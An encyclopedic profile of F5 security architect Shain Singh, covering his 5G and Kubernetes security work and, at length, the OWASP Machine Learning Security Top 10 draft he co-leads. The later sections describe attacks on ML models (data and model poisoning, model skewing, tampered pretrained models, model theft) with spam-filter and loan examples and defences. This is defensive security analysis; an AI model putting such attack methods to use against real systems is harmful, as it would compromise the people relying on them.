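# Shain Singh: security architect at F5 and co-lead of the OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10

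## Security architecture at F5 and the route to OWASP

Shain Singh is a security architect in Melbourne, Australia, who has worked on cloud and mobile-network security at the technology company F5. He is best known for the *OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10*, a volunteer-written list of the main security risks of machine learning systems. He wrote its initial version with Sagar Bhure and helps lead the project.

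F5 is a US company whose products route, balance and protect traffic to applications and APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. Its BIG-IP line sits in front of the servers that run an application, shares requests among them, handles encryption for them and screens out attacks. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers publish free security guidance. F5's products defend against much the same attacks that OWASP's guidance covers.

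A security architect decides where a system needs defences, including which connections to encrypt, which component checks a caller's identity and what the logs must record. At a company that sells security products, much of the work is with customers. FST's biography *David Arthur* describes another regional security architect at F5, who looks after the company's security products across Australia and New Zealand, speaks about threats and industry trends, and helps customers improve their defences. Singh's public work for F5 is similar and consists mostly of talks, writing and demonstrations, mainly for telecom operators.

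### Titles and dates

Singh's job titles come from bylines and speaker listings, and those that can be dated are from around 2021. His byline in an article for CRN India is "5G & Cloud Security Architect APCJ, F5" (APCJ stands for Asia Pacific, China and Japan). The article is undated but looks ahead to an Indian 5G launch in the second half of 2021, so it probably dates from that year. F5 gave him nearly the same title, "Cloud/5G Security Architect, APCJ", for a webinar at the end of 2021 that he presented with Foo-Bang Chan, F5's edge computing architect for the region. The listing for another webinar, *How 5G Success Starts With Your Cloud-Native Infrastructure*, has the title without the region. That webinar is undated but is very unlikely to predate November 2020, when F5 announced the two products it covers.

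Sources from after 2021 connect Singh with F5 but don't give his job title. In October 2023, AubreyKingF5 announced in *This Month In Security* that Singh and Bhure would be guests on an episode of F5's security show, and introduced them as leads of the OWASP list. An F5 code repository that lists Singh as a maintainer was updated as late as May 2025, but maintainers can stay listed long after they change jobs. His current employer and his jobs before F5 are unconfirmed.

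### Running a mobile network on Kubernetes

The undated webinar is the clearest statement of the problem Singh worked on. A mobile network's core is the set of systems behind the radio masts that check who a subscriber is, set up data connections and keep billing records. Operators used to run many of these functions on dedicated equipment. A 5G core instead consists of many small programs, each packaged in a container, which operators commonly run on Kubernetes, open-source software that manages containers across many machines.

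Kubernetes was developed around web applications, and the standard entry point to a Kubernetes cluster handles web traffic. Telecom equipment uses other protocols. In a 4G network, Diameter carries subscriber and charging queries, GTP carries subscribers' data, and SIP sets up calls. An operator cannot shut all this down as soon as it launches 5G, so the new core has to exchange messages with the old one for years.

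Kubernetes also makes security difficult. It constantly starts, stops and moves containers, which changes their network addresses, so a firewall rule written for a fixed address soon goes out of date. By default, any container in a cluster can contact any other, and Kubernetes does not encrypt the traffic between them. These problems explain the webinar's claim that Kubernetes "isn't natively equipped" for the visibility, control and security that operators' infrastructure teams need. Singh still argued for more Kubernetes, and the session recommended it from the core of the network to the far edge, where the computers sit close to the customer.

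F5 responded with two products, BIG-IP Service Proxy for Kubernetes and Carrier-Grade Aspen Mesh. CXO Insight Middle East's *F5 Introduces Solutions for Cloud-Native 5G Infrastructure* (2020) describes their features at launch. A single request illustrates what each product does. Suppose a customer with a prepaid plan opens a video on a 4G phone. To check whether the customer has credit left, a gateway in the old network sends a Diameter message to the operator's charging system, which now runs in a Kubernetes cluster.

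The message reaches Service Proxy for Kubernetes at the edge of the cluster, where a firewall checks whether this kind of traffic may enter. Since the proxy supports Diameter as well as web protocols, it can handle the message as a charging request and pass it to a running copy of the charging program. It finds the running copies through Kubernetes, so the operator does not have to keep a list by hand.

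To answer, the charging program has to look up the customer's balance in another program inside the cluster, and Aspen Mesh handles the connection between them. Aspen Mesh is a service mesh built on Istio, a widely used open-source mesh. In a service mesh, a small proxy beside each program usually carries that program's traffic. The proxies at the two ends show each other certificates, which is called mutual TLS, and then encrypt the connection. The programs themselves need no changes, which helps when an operator buys them from several vendors. The mesh also records which program contacted which, and includes a tool for capturing packets. Engineers need this tool because tapping an encrypted connection from outside yields only scrambled data, and operators also have to meet legal demands for interception.

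The reply goes back by the same route, and the video plays or does not.

This division is sensible but has limits. An attacker who takes over the charging program also gains its certificate, which proves which program is calling but not that it is behaving properly. F5 described the mesh's encryption as covering HTTP/2 and TCP traffic. GTP uses neither, and Diameter does not always run over TCP, so some telecom traffic inside a cluster would need other protection. Each proxy also adds a little delay. The webinar's promise of processing "within sub millisecond latency" at the edge concerns the network as a whole, and F5 published no measurement of the delay its own products add. At launch it reported tests with several large operators but did not name them.

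By the end of 2021, operators were already in early customer trials, but gains in efficiency and security were "less evident", according to a webinar given by Singh and Chan. They identified managing containers and controlling access as the pressing difficulties, then discussed the security measures in Release 16 of the specifications from 3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks.

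### Machine learning as a defence

In the CRN India article, Singh writes about machine learning. His main worry is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker uses many devices to flood a server with traffic. He cites a forecast by the market-research firm IDC of 41.6 billion connected devices by 2025, any of which could become a source or target of such traffic. People cannot respond by hand at that scale, so he argues that "automation will be the language of 5G". Security platforms would use machine learning to watch the network, detect attacks and stop them sooner after detection.

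The argument from scale is sound but limited. The article's description of the attack is less precise. It says that floods of traffic expose customer data as well as take services down, but a data leak generally requires some further weakness. The article reports no test of a machine learning defence, and it considers machine learning only as a tool for the defender. It does not mention that someone might attack the model, for instance by feeding it misleading data so that it learns to ignore a flood. The ML Top 10 is about attacks of that sort.

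5G also brought telecom security closer to web application security, the field in which OWASP made its name. F5's *Keeping Up the Pace in Safeguarding Your Networks from Cyberattacks* explains that 5G makes heavy use of HTTP/2 and web-style APIs, so attackers can use ready-made web tools against a mobile network. An architect who protects a 5G core therefore has to know about web application security.

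### A firewall in the release pipeline

The best-documented engineering work bearing Singh's name is F5's public demonstration *Security in CI/CD pipelines with NGINX App Protect*. NGINX App Protect is a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a web application or API and blocks those that look like attacks. A CI/CD pipeline automatically tests and releases changes to software. The demonstration's main example application is HAPI FHIR, open-source software for exchanging health records, which stands in for a digital health service.

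The reason for connecting the firewall to the pipeline is partly social. F5 acknowledges in *Modern App and API Security* that development teams often treat the security team as an obstacle to get around. It recommends that the security team write firewall rules, called policies, that developers can apply to their own applications without waiting for anyone.

When a developer changes the code of the health application, F5 has the following happen:

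1. Checks run on the developer's own machine as soon as the developer records the change, and the project asks for a digital signature on it.
2. Semgrep, a scanner that reads source code without running it, looks for insecure patterns. Other tools check the outside libraries that the application relies on and propose updates.
3. Argo CD, a program that keeps a Kubernetes cluster in step with a set of files, deploys the new version.
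4. Newman, a tool that sends prepared requests to an API and checks the replies, tests whether the firewall blocks what it should and lets through what it should.

The demonstration also uses ZAP, an open-source scanner long known as OWASP ZAP, to check the running applications for weaknesses. The findings go into the project's public issue list.

A change to the firewall policy can be deployed the same way. F5's training exercise *GitOps continuous delivery for NGINX App Protect with ArgoCD* keeps the policy in a file next to the one that describes the application, and Argo CD can apply a change to either automatically. Suppose a security engineer tightens the rule against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a form or search box. Such commands often contain an apostrophe, so a rule that is too crude will stop the attack but also stop a nurse from looking up a patient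 called O'Brien. Newman's tests are meant to catch both missed attacks and blocked legitimate requests, but they will catch this mistake only if the prepared requests include a name like O'Brien.

The firewall tests run after deployment, so a bad rule is already in force when a test fails. This harms nobody in a demonstration, but a hospital would want to run the same tests on a separate copy of the system first.

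The Open Source Security Foundation's automated Scorecard provides an outside check on how well the project followed its own advice. In a report dated 25 June, it gave the repository 8.3 out of 10 (OpenSSF, 2024). All 28 merged changes it checked had gone through automated tests, and it found no known vulnerabilities. The settings required two reviewers for every change, but Scorecard found no human review on any of the three changes it sampled and scored the project zero on that item. The report does not explain the mismatch. A two-reviewer rule may have been impractical for a small demonstration with two maintainers.

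Singh very likely wrote part of the project's code as well as maintaining it. The project lists two maintainers by their GitHub usernames, shsingh, which is Singh's, and leonseng. The Scorecard report lists seven entries for the organisations behind recent contributors, and six of them match organisations on the shsingh profile, including one for the ML Top 10. How the two maintainers divided the work is unclear. The project's files date from May 2023 to May 2025, so the demonstration overlapped with the early work on the ML Top 10.

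### What else is on his profile

The shsingh profile on GitHub has at some point featured F5's BIG-IP Kubernetes gateway. According to F5, the gateway converts traffic rules written in the standard Kubernetes format into settings for a BIG-IP device, a subject close to that of the 5G webinar. Pinning a repository to the top of a profile shows interest in it, not authorship. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, lists five people as having made the gateway's 165 recorded changes, with one of them making about four-fifths. Neither F5 nor Ecosyste.ms connects Singh with the work, so he should get no credit for it.

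The same caution applies to another pin, the certification programme of the Cloud Native Telecom Initiative, because nothing identifies Singh as one of its authors. LF Networking, the Linux Foundation's group for networking projects, runs the programme to show whether telecom software works properly on platforms such as Kubernetes. Vendors test their own products and submit the results for the community to review. The programme addresses the problem Singh discussed in his webinars, but from the buyer's side.

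One pinned repository is under his own account. It contains attack tools built by working through exercises from books, with the stated aim of learning to write software in TypeScript, Go, Rust and Python. Two OWASP repositories on machine learning security, the ML Top 10 and a related verification standard, are pinned first.

How Singh moved from telecom networks to machine learning security is harder to establish. He discussed it with Harriet Farlow, a host of the AI Security Podcast, in an episode on *the OWASP ML Security Top 10 with co-lead Shain Singh*. Farlow, who calls him a friend, writes in the show notes that they discuss the list, guidance for organisations and "how he got here", but the notes do not include his account. The dated sources cover only the start and end of the move. In 2021 he was recommending machine learning to telecom operators as a defence, and by October 2023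 F5's own show was presenting him as a leader of the OWASP project on how machine learning can be attacked.

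## The 2023 draft of the Machine Learning Security Top 10

The project's repository credits Bhure and Singh with the first version of the ML Top 10. The list had ten entries by late February 2023, when Rob van der Veer, founder of the AI Exchange, a separate OWASP guide, sent comments on it over Slack. Singh copied them into a GitHub issue, *fix: merge review from @robvanderveer*. Draft v0.3, from later that year, lists Bhure, Singh and van der Veer as lead authors.

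The repository also roughly records what each contributor did, using emoji beside their names. Singh and Bhure both have the symbols for content, code, documentation, reviewing, answering questions and promotion. Only Bhure has the research symbol, and only Singh has the one for project management. Van der Veer has no content symbol, which is consistent with his having joined as a reviewer. It is unclear who wrote which entry.

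OWASP had an earlier, similar project called Top 5 Machine Learning Risks, led by Talal Albacha and Sebastien Deleersnyder. OWASP planned to publish a new list every year, first as a public draft and then as a final version after discussion at a conference. The archived project news on OWASP's old wiki runs from an introductory webinar in September 2017 to June 2018 and includes two team meetings, but the download section still reads "TBD". Draft v0.3 does not mention the Top 5, and there is no sign that Singh and Bhure built on it.

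OWASP says the ML Top 10 is mainly for developers, application security experts, and the engineers who build and run machine learning systems. Its scope covers deliberate attacks and "security hygiene", meaning routine good practice in building and running these systems. However, all ten entries in the draft describe an attacker, and hygiene appears mainly among the defences. For example, no entry covers accidentally leaving training data open to the internet, though several include advice to restrict access.

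The stated aim changed too. In an early version of the repository text, Bhure and Singh promised "a standard awareness document", the phrase OWASP uses for its well-known list of web application risks. In later text, the aim is an overview of the top ten issues. This more modest aim fits the draft better, because the draft does not explain how its authors chose or ordered the ten. By contrast, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) tested its separate list for large language models against thousands of real incidents.

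### The ten entries

A machine learning model picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It stores what it has learned as numbers called parameters. The draft's entries, in order, are:

1. Input manipulation attack: an attacker alters what goes into the model so that it gives a wrong answer. In the draft's example, small changes to a picture of a cat make an image classifier label it a dog.
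2. Data poisoning attack: an attacker tampers with the examples that the model learns from.
3. Model inversion attack: an attacker reverse-engineers the model to extract information from it, such as personal details from a face recognition system.
4. Membership inference attack: an attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one person's finances, was in the training data.
5. Model theft: an attacker obtains the model's parameters and can then run a copy.
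6. AI supply chain attacks: an attacker modifies or replaces a software library, model or data set that the system depends on. The draft's example is a doctored copy of a popular library such as NumPy, uploaded to a public repository.
7. Transfer learning attack: developers often take a model that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task. An attacker who tampers with the original can make a face recognition system accept the attacker as a legitimate user.
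8. Model skewing: an attacker shifts the make-up of the training data, for example by sending a bank's loan model false reports about past applicants.
9. Output integrity attack: an attacker changes the result after the model has produced it. Doctors may then see a wrong diagnosis even if the model was right.
10. Model poisoning: an attacker changes the model's parameters, so that a bank's cheque reader takes a 5 for a 2.

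Van der Veer's review clearly affected the names. The first entry was originally "adversarial attack", but he pointed out that researchers also use "adversarial" for data poisoning and other attacks, and suggested "input manipulation". The tenth was "neural net reprogramming", although an attacker can also change the parameters of other kinds of model. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks*, from August 2023, still has both old names, along with "model stealing" for theft and "corrupted packages" for supply chain attacks.

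The descriptions changed less, and some are questionable. The draft describes membership inference as an attacker manipulating the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information. The term usually means inferring whether a given data point was in the training set, as it does in MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, and this requires no tampering. In the draft's example, the attacker trains a model on records from a financial organisation, then queries it to find out whether a certain person's record was among them. This is also hard to follow, because an attacker who already has the records could check them directly.

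Van der Veer had said that he did not understand this example. He had also objected to the advice to use less training data, because a model with fewer examples is more likely to memorise them, and memorised records are easier to detect. He had complained, too, that standard remedies for memorising were missing. Draft v0.3 keeps the example and the advice, but it does recommend regularisation, which is one of those remedies.

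His comment on model theft matters more in practice. He wrote that an attacker usually does not need the model's parameters and can instead collect its answers to many inputs and train a new model on them. Encrypting the original, the first defence in the draft, does not stop this. The draft also recommends limiting and monitoring use of the model, which is more relevant.

Some entries also overlap. Under the draft's definitions, a tampered model that a developer downloads and adapts counts as both a supply chain attack and a transfer learning attack. *The True Nature of Most Threats Behind AI-ML* (2026), a set of conference slides, classes seven of the ten entries as data-centric, so some overlap was likely. The overlap is greatest among the entries on poisoning and skewing.

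### Data poisoning, model skewing and model poisoning

The draft defines data poisoning as manipulating the training data, model skewing as manipulating the *distribution* of the training data, and model poisoning as manipulating the model's parameters. With a spam filter, an attacker could poison the data by breaking into the archive of training emails and changing the labels. If the filter also learns from users' reports, an attacker could skew the model by repeatedly marking junk as "not spam". An attacker could poison the model by getting into the server and editing the trained filter.

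Model poisoning deserves its own entry because it takes a different kind of access from data poisoning, and an audit of the training data would not detect it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also gives model poisoning a separate heading in its taxonomy of attacks. But the draft's cheque example blurs the distinction, because the attacker may alter either the parameters or the training images. Van der Veer had suggested leaving the training data out of this entry. M S Nishanth (2023), one of the draft's contributors, showed the same confusion in a talk in *Null Hyderabad Nov'23*, illustrating model poisoning with a spam filter trained on poisoned data.

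Regularisation, one of the recommended defences, has a similar problem. It discourages extreme parameter values during training, so it cannot stop someone who edits the parameters afterwards. The draft's advice to protect the parameters with cryptography addresses this attack more directly.

Data poisoning and model skewing cannot be separated by definition, because anyone who adds mislabelled emails to a training set changes its distribution. A textbook from eCampusOntario describes data poisoning as modifying the distribution of training data, in almost the same words the draft uses for skewing. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's research on fighting online abuse, treats skewing as the most common type of data poisoning. Van der Veer asked whether the two were the same, but draft v0.3 kept both.

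Treating skewing separately is still useful in practice because an attacker can do it without touching stored data. F-Secure's *Adversarial attacks against AI* describes skewing as subtly retraining an online model, one that keeps learning while in use. The draft's loan example fits this description. The attacker sends the bank fake feedback that high-risk applicants got loans in the past. The bank retrains the model on that feedback, which gives the attacker's own application a better chance.

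A bank could therefore secure its archive and still be exposed, so the draft recommends defending against skewing by checking that feedback is genuine and comparing the model's predictions with what actually happened. The second check is stronger here because a digital signature proves who sent the feedback, but not that it is true. Model skewing is best understood as data poisoning through the feedback channel, so it doesn't work well as a separate category, though it is useful on a checklist.

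### A poisoned spam filter

The draft's main example of data poisoning is a spam filter trained on labelled emails. The attacker adds spam labelled as legitimate to the training data by hacking into the network, exploiting a flaw in the storage software or bribing the people who label the emails. Once trained on this data, the filter lets similar spam through.

The draft does not estimate how much bad data this takes. Nelson and colleagues measured it in 2008 for a related attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter. By controlling 1% of the training messages, an attacker could make the filter block enough legitimate mail to be unusable. A targeted attack, by someone with good information about one email, kept that email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time. One of the two defences they tried greatly weakened the first attack.

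The draft recommends eight defences against different parts of the attack. Encryption, firewalls and access limits make it harder for an outsider to reach the stored emails. Keeping training data separate from live data means that a break-in to the mail system does not automatically expose the training set. None of these measures stops a bribed labeller, who has permission to access the data. To counter bribery, the draft suggests having several people check the labels, so that the attacker has to bribe more of them.

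Other defences detect bad data that has already got in. Audits and anomaly detection can pick up a sudden change, such as a jump in the share of emails labelled legitimate. The company can also test the trained filter on emails it kept out of training, but this helps only if the test includes the kind of spam the attacker wants to get through. Even then, the damage can be hard to notice. If five of 1,000 test emails are fake invoices, and the poisoned filter misses all five where it used to catch them, its accuracy falls by half a percentage point, which engineers could easily put down to chance.

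The draft also suggests an ensemble, in which the company trains several models on different parts of the data and combines their answers. This is meant to force an attacker to compromise several models instead of one. It works when the bad emails are few enough to leave most of the models untouched. If the attacker controls 1% of a large collection and the company divides it at random, about 1% of each model's data will come from the attacker.

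### What the scores mean

Every entry has a table of risk scores. Data poisoning gets 3 for exploitability, which the draft labels "moderate", 2 for detectability ("difficult") and 4 for technical impact ("moderate"). On a plain reading, the attack takes some effort, is hard to notice and does fairly serious damage. It also gets 4 for "ML application specific" and 3 for "ML operations specific", which the draft does not define.

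According to a note beneath each table, the scores are "only a sample" for one scenario, here the spam filter, and the real risk depends on the particular system. A company that lets outside contractors label its emails faces more risk than one whose own security staff label them.

| Entry in draft v0.3 | Exploitability | Detectability | Technical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | 5 | 3 | 5 |
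| Data poisoning | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Model inversion | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Membership inference | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Model theft | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| AI supply chain | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Transfer learning | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model skewing | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Output integrity | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Model poisoning | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The scores appear to run from 1 to 5, but the draft has no key and no formula for combining them. Adding them up would be a mistake, because a high exploitability score means that the attack is easy, while a high detectability score usually helps the defender, since the attack is easy to notice.

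Even that reading does not fit every entry. Supply chain attacks score 5 for detectability, "easy", although according to the same entry they can go unnoticed for a long time. In OWASP's 2017 list of web application risks, detectability meant how easily someone could find the weakness. That meaning would suit the supply chain entry better, since anyone can see that a project relies on outside code, but it does not fit entries that describe how hard the attack is to spot.

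The technical impact scores are just as uncertain. Three entries score 5 with the label "difficult", and the comments beside them describe the skill an attack takes rather than the harm it does. The draft rates model skewing as easy to exploit, but describes it in the impact column as "a technically complex task". Data poisoning scores 4 with no comment, so its score could refer to either harm or skill.

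The scores do not explain the order of the list either. Data poisoning is second despite having the lowest exploitability score of the ten. For someone protecting a spam filter, the text in the data poisoning table is more useful than the numbers because it describes the weakness as a lack of data validation and too little monitoring of the training data.

### Changes to the entries since v0.3

In May 2024, Rallapalli Nagarjun's *A Practical Approach to OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10* still used draft v0.3 to demonstrate each vulnerability on a sample application. A Japanese translation of OWASP's later text has the same ten entries, still numbered as a 2023 list, with only the sixth retitled, as "ML Supply Chain Attacks". FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, part of an AI governance framework for financial firms, also uses the new title.

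The supply chain entry is also the one that changed substantially. The later version of OWASP's *ML Supply Chain Attacks* extends to the platforms companies use to manage and deploy models, and to model hubs, the websites where people share trained models. In one new example, an attacker finds a company's model server open to the internet with no login. In another, the attacker impersonates an organisation on a model hub and uploads a malicious model, which an employee of the target company downloads. The exploitability score fell from 5 to 4, and the technical impact score rose from 4 to 5.

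OWASP's *Data Poisoning Attack* has the same defences, spam example and scores as in v0.3. *Model Skewing* still defines skewing as manipulating the distribution of the training data, so the overlap that van der Veer questioned in February 2023 remains.

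## Leading the project since the first draft

An OWASP project leader is a volunteer who answers to the foundation for a project. Under OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021), leaders are the project's main contacts and must keep it within the foundation's rules and get its work done. Each project needs two to five leaders, who must be OWASP members, though anyone may contribute. Leaders should aim for at least one release a year, and OWASP can ask them annually to confirm that they want to continue. If a project goes inactive, the foundation can remove its leaders and look for new ones.

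Leaders run the project and choose who joins them, but they cannot sign contracts or hold a bank account for it. If they leave OWASP, it keeps the project and its name, although they may copy the material and continue under another name.

Under the policy, leaders also hold their roles as individuals. Singh and Bhure have both worked at F5, but F5 has no claim to either role, and a leader who changes jobs can stay on. OWASP's *Charter* for the ML Top 10 adds little about the work itself beyond instructing leaders to follow the foundation's policies and its handbook for project leaders.

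### How Singh and Bhure share the work

The symbols beside contributors' names in the repository follow a scheme called All Contributors. Singh, unlike Bhure, is credited with project management, which the scheme's *Emoji Key* describes as "planning and coordination". Bhure has a credit for research that Singh lacks, and the key's example of research is literature reviews. Singh therefore probably did more of the organising, and Bhure more of the background reading.

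Among the symbols they share, "code" covers any commit or pull request, the usual ways of changing files on GitHub, so in a project that is mostly text it doesn't necessarily involve programming. "Review" means checking changes that other people propose. The symbols don't show how much each person contributed, so someone who corrected one sentence could have the same symbol as someone who wrote several entries.

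Other records of Singh's work are consistent with his project management credit. He copied van der Veer's Slack comments into GitHub, where other contributors could follow them up. The feedback form on the list's OWASP front page assigns each new report to his account, shsingh, and marks it for sorting. He also edited the front page of the project's contributor wiki on 24 August 2023 (OWASP, 2023). The number of reports he has handled is unknown.

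### Presenting the list

Singh and Bhure presented the project on episode 14 of F5's *This Month In Security*, the September 2023 edition, which AubreyKingF5 posted on 17 October. Aubrey King hosted the episode, which also included a roundtable and a report from a colloquium called Vuln4Cast. The appearance shows that F5 was willing to promote the project, but it is weaker evidence of outside interest because the show was F5's own.

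Singh also discussed the list on Farlow's podcast in 2025. No available conference programme or recording confirms a talk by him about it.

Other contributors did speak at events. NorthSec, a security conference in Montreal, lists a workshop by Bhure in which participants build machine learning tools and then attack vulnerable ones. The workshop covers several of the Top 10's subjects, including data poisoning and model theft. Nishanth presented the Top 10 itself in Hyderabad in November 2023.

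All Contributors has a separate symbol for talks, which Singh does not have. Nishanth doesn't have it either, despite the Hyderabad talk, so its absence is weak evidence that Singh has given no talks.

### From two leaders to three

Van der Veer was a lead author of draft v0.3, but he may never have held the OWASP position of project leader for the ML Top 10. F5's October 2023 announcement named only Singh and Bhure as leads. Van der Veer already had his own project, which he founded in 2022 and which became the AI Exchange, and OWASP advises people to lead only a few projects.

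By May 2026 the project had three leaders. OWASP's *リーダー*, a Japanese translation of the project's leaders page, lists them as Singh, Bhure and Ben Kereopa-Yorke. It then lists a core team of Mikołaj Kowalczyk, Aryan Kenchappagol and Priyadharshini Parthasarathy. Van der Veer is in neither group.

A translation can lag behind the original, but the page it translates is some evidence of who leads the project. According to OWASP's *Project Handbook*, which is itself a draft, a project appoints or removes a leader by editing its leaders file. Sessionize's speaker profile, *Ben Kereopa-Yorke*, also matches the translation, describing him as a co-lead of the list and a senior security researcher at Microsoft in Melbourne, the same city as Singh.

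It is unclear when he joined. A November 2025 copy of Bhure and Singh's repository credits ten people by name, but not him. He may have become a leader after that, or his work may not have involved the repository. Kowalczyk and Kenchappagol are both credited there for code, documentation, answering questions and promotion, so at least two of the core team had already worked on the project.

With only Singh and Bhure, the project had the minimum number of leaders OWASP requires, and if either had left, it would have had three months to find a replacement. With Kereopa-Yorke as a third leader, one can leave without taking the project below that minimum. Adding Kereopa-Yorke also gives the project a leader from outside F5.

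### The verification standard

The Machine Learning Security Verification Standard is the other OWASP machine learning project pinned on Singh's profile. OWASP accepted it on 25 January 2023, about a month before van der Veer sent his comments on the ML Top 10.

Unlike a list of risks, a verification standard sets requirements that a tester can check one by one. The draft's spam filter example involves a bribed labeller, and the draft advises having several people check the labels. A standard could turn that advice into a requirement that two people label each training email independently and that the company keep a record of both decisions. A tester could then pick 100 emails and look for the records.

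OWASP gives three uses for the machine learning standard: measuring how far to trust a system, guiding developers on what to build, and setting security requirements in contracts. A bank buying a spam filter could make payment depend on the seller meeting the two-labeller requirement. If the contract cited only the ML Top 10, the bank and the seller could easily disagree about whether the seller had done enough to prevent data poisoning.

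A system can pass such a test and still be insecure, because an attacker could bribe both labellers or use a method that no requirement covers. A standard also takes much more work to write than a list, since each requirement must be specific enough to test and still make sense for many kinds of system.

Judging by the standard's front page, that work had barely begun. OWASP writes there that the requirements "will be developed", and the only news item is the project's acceptance. The page lists no requirements, leaders or authors. Since a pin shows only interest, Singh's role in the standard is unconfirmed.

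OWASP has since started a broader project, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, or AISVS. OWASP describes it as a catalogue of testable requirements covering an AI system from data collection to retirement. Its three levels of verification let a company apply stricter checks to systems that need more protection. *AI Security Overview*, from van der Veer's OWASP AI Exchange, recommends AISVS to people who want to audit an AI application. It does not mention the machine learning standard, which AISVS seems to have overtaken.

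### Incubator, Lab or flagship

OWASP sorts its projects into three levels of maturity. An Incubator project is experimental. A Lab project has produced something valuable and is reliable for most uses, but needs polish. A Production project is highly reliable and has good documentation. "Flagship" is a separate title for the projects that matter most to OWASP's strategy, whatever their level.

OWASP's pages list the ML Top 10 at different project levels. The repository had an Incubator badge in November 2025, and so did the Japanese translation of the front page in May 2026. OWASP's central list, *Other Projects*, had the ML Top 10 under Lab in April 2026 and the verification standard under Incubator.

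Lab is probably the correct status for the ML Top 10. A project has to apply for promotion, whereas the badge is just text in the repository that stays until someone changes it. But the central list also has errors. In April 2026, its flagship section still omitted the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project, which had both become flagship projects in March 2025.

Bhure's NorthSec conference biography, *Sagar Bhure*, calls the ML Top 10 "an OWASP flagship project". The Incubator badge does not disprove this, because a project can be a flagship at any level, as a discussion in early 2025 made clear.

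That February, Steve Springett, then vice chair of OWASP's board, asked the Project Committee to consider flagship status for the large language model list, then at Lab level, and the AI Exchange, then an Incubator project (Springett, 2025, *Flagship status for two AI projects*). Björn Kimminich reported after the committee met that the decision was the board's alone, since it could depend on strategic or political factors that the committee knew little about. Springett replied that the committee's charter required it to make a recommendation, and said he would put a motion to the board himself. Both projects received flagship status the next month, the language model list as part of the new GenAI Security Project.

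Better evidence against the biography comes from the OWASP AI Exchange, which counts only two flagship AI projects, itself and the GenAI Security Project. OWASP's central list of flagships also omits the ML Top 10. There is no sign that the ML Top 10 was once a flagship and later lost that status, so the biography is almost certainly wrong.

The two flagships are much larger. In the same discussion, Scott Clinton of the language model project reported five new sponsors in a month, a community of more than 10,000 people and over 1,000 downloads a day of several of its guides. By September 2026 the community had passed 30,000, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project. The AI Exchange has more than 170 authors and has contributed 70 pages to a European standard that supports the EU's AI Act. GitHub lists 13 contributors to the ML Top 10. These figures measure different things, but they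 help explain why the board saw the two flagships as strategic.

The ML Top 10 also gets little promotion from other OWASP AI projects. The AI Exchange's guide to OWASP's work on AI recommends the language model list for a quick overview of the risks to language models, and the AI Exchange itself for securing AI systems of any kind. It does not mention the ML Top 10, although van der Veer was a lead author of v0.3. The guide therefore points a bank that uses a model to approve loans, or a hospital that uses one to read scans, to the AI Exchange, which covers such models but is over 300 pages long. The ML Top 10 is still useful as a short introduction to attacks on them.

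### Still a draft

OWASP does not appear to have released a final version of the ML Top 10. In July 2026 OWASP still labeled the current version a draft that "is being modified frequently" on its page for the list. A June copy of the list's own site, OWASP's *Introduction*, had the same notice. The latest numbered draft on record is v0.3, from 2023.

The notice refers readers to the project's wiki for release dates. The wiki's front page, which Singh edited in August 2023, links to the draft but gives no date for a final version.

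The supply chain entry has changed substantially since v0.3, but other entries have hardly changed, so "frequently" is generous. OWASP's *Project Website Status*, with data from January 2025, lists the ML Top 10 neither among the 45 projects that had updated their pages in the previous 60 days nor among the 111 inactivated projects. Two months without an update over the new year would mean little for a volunteer project, but three years without a final version suggest slow progress.

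OWASP's policy gives the leaders some leeway, since projects only "should endeavor" to make a release each year. The foundation still listed the ML Top 10 among its Lab projects in April 2026, so it had evidently not closed the project for inactivity. By comparison, the language model list had editions in both 2025 and 2026.

The lack of fixed editions is a practical problem for anyone who uses the ML Top 10. For example, a company's security rules might require suppliers to address "ML06:2023", the supply chain entry. That entry has kept its number since v0.3, but its title, examples and scores have changed, so the rule would also need to give the date of the text it refers to.
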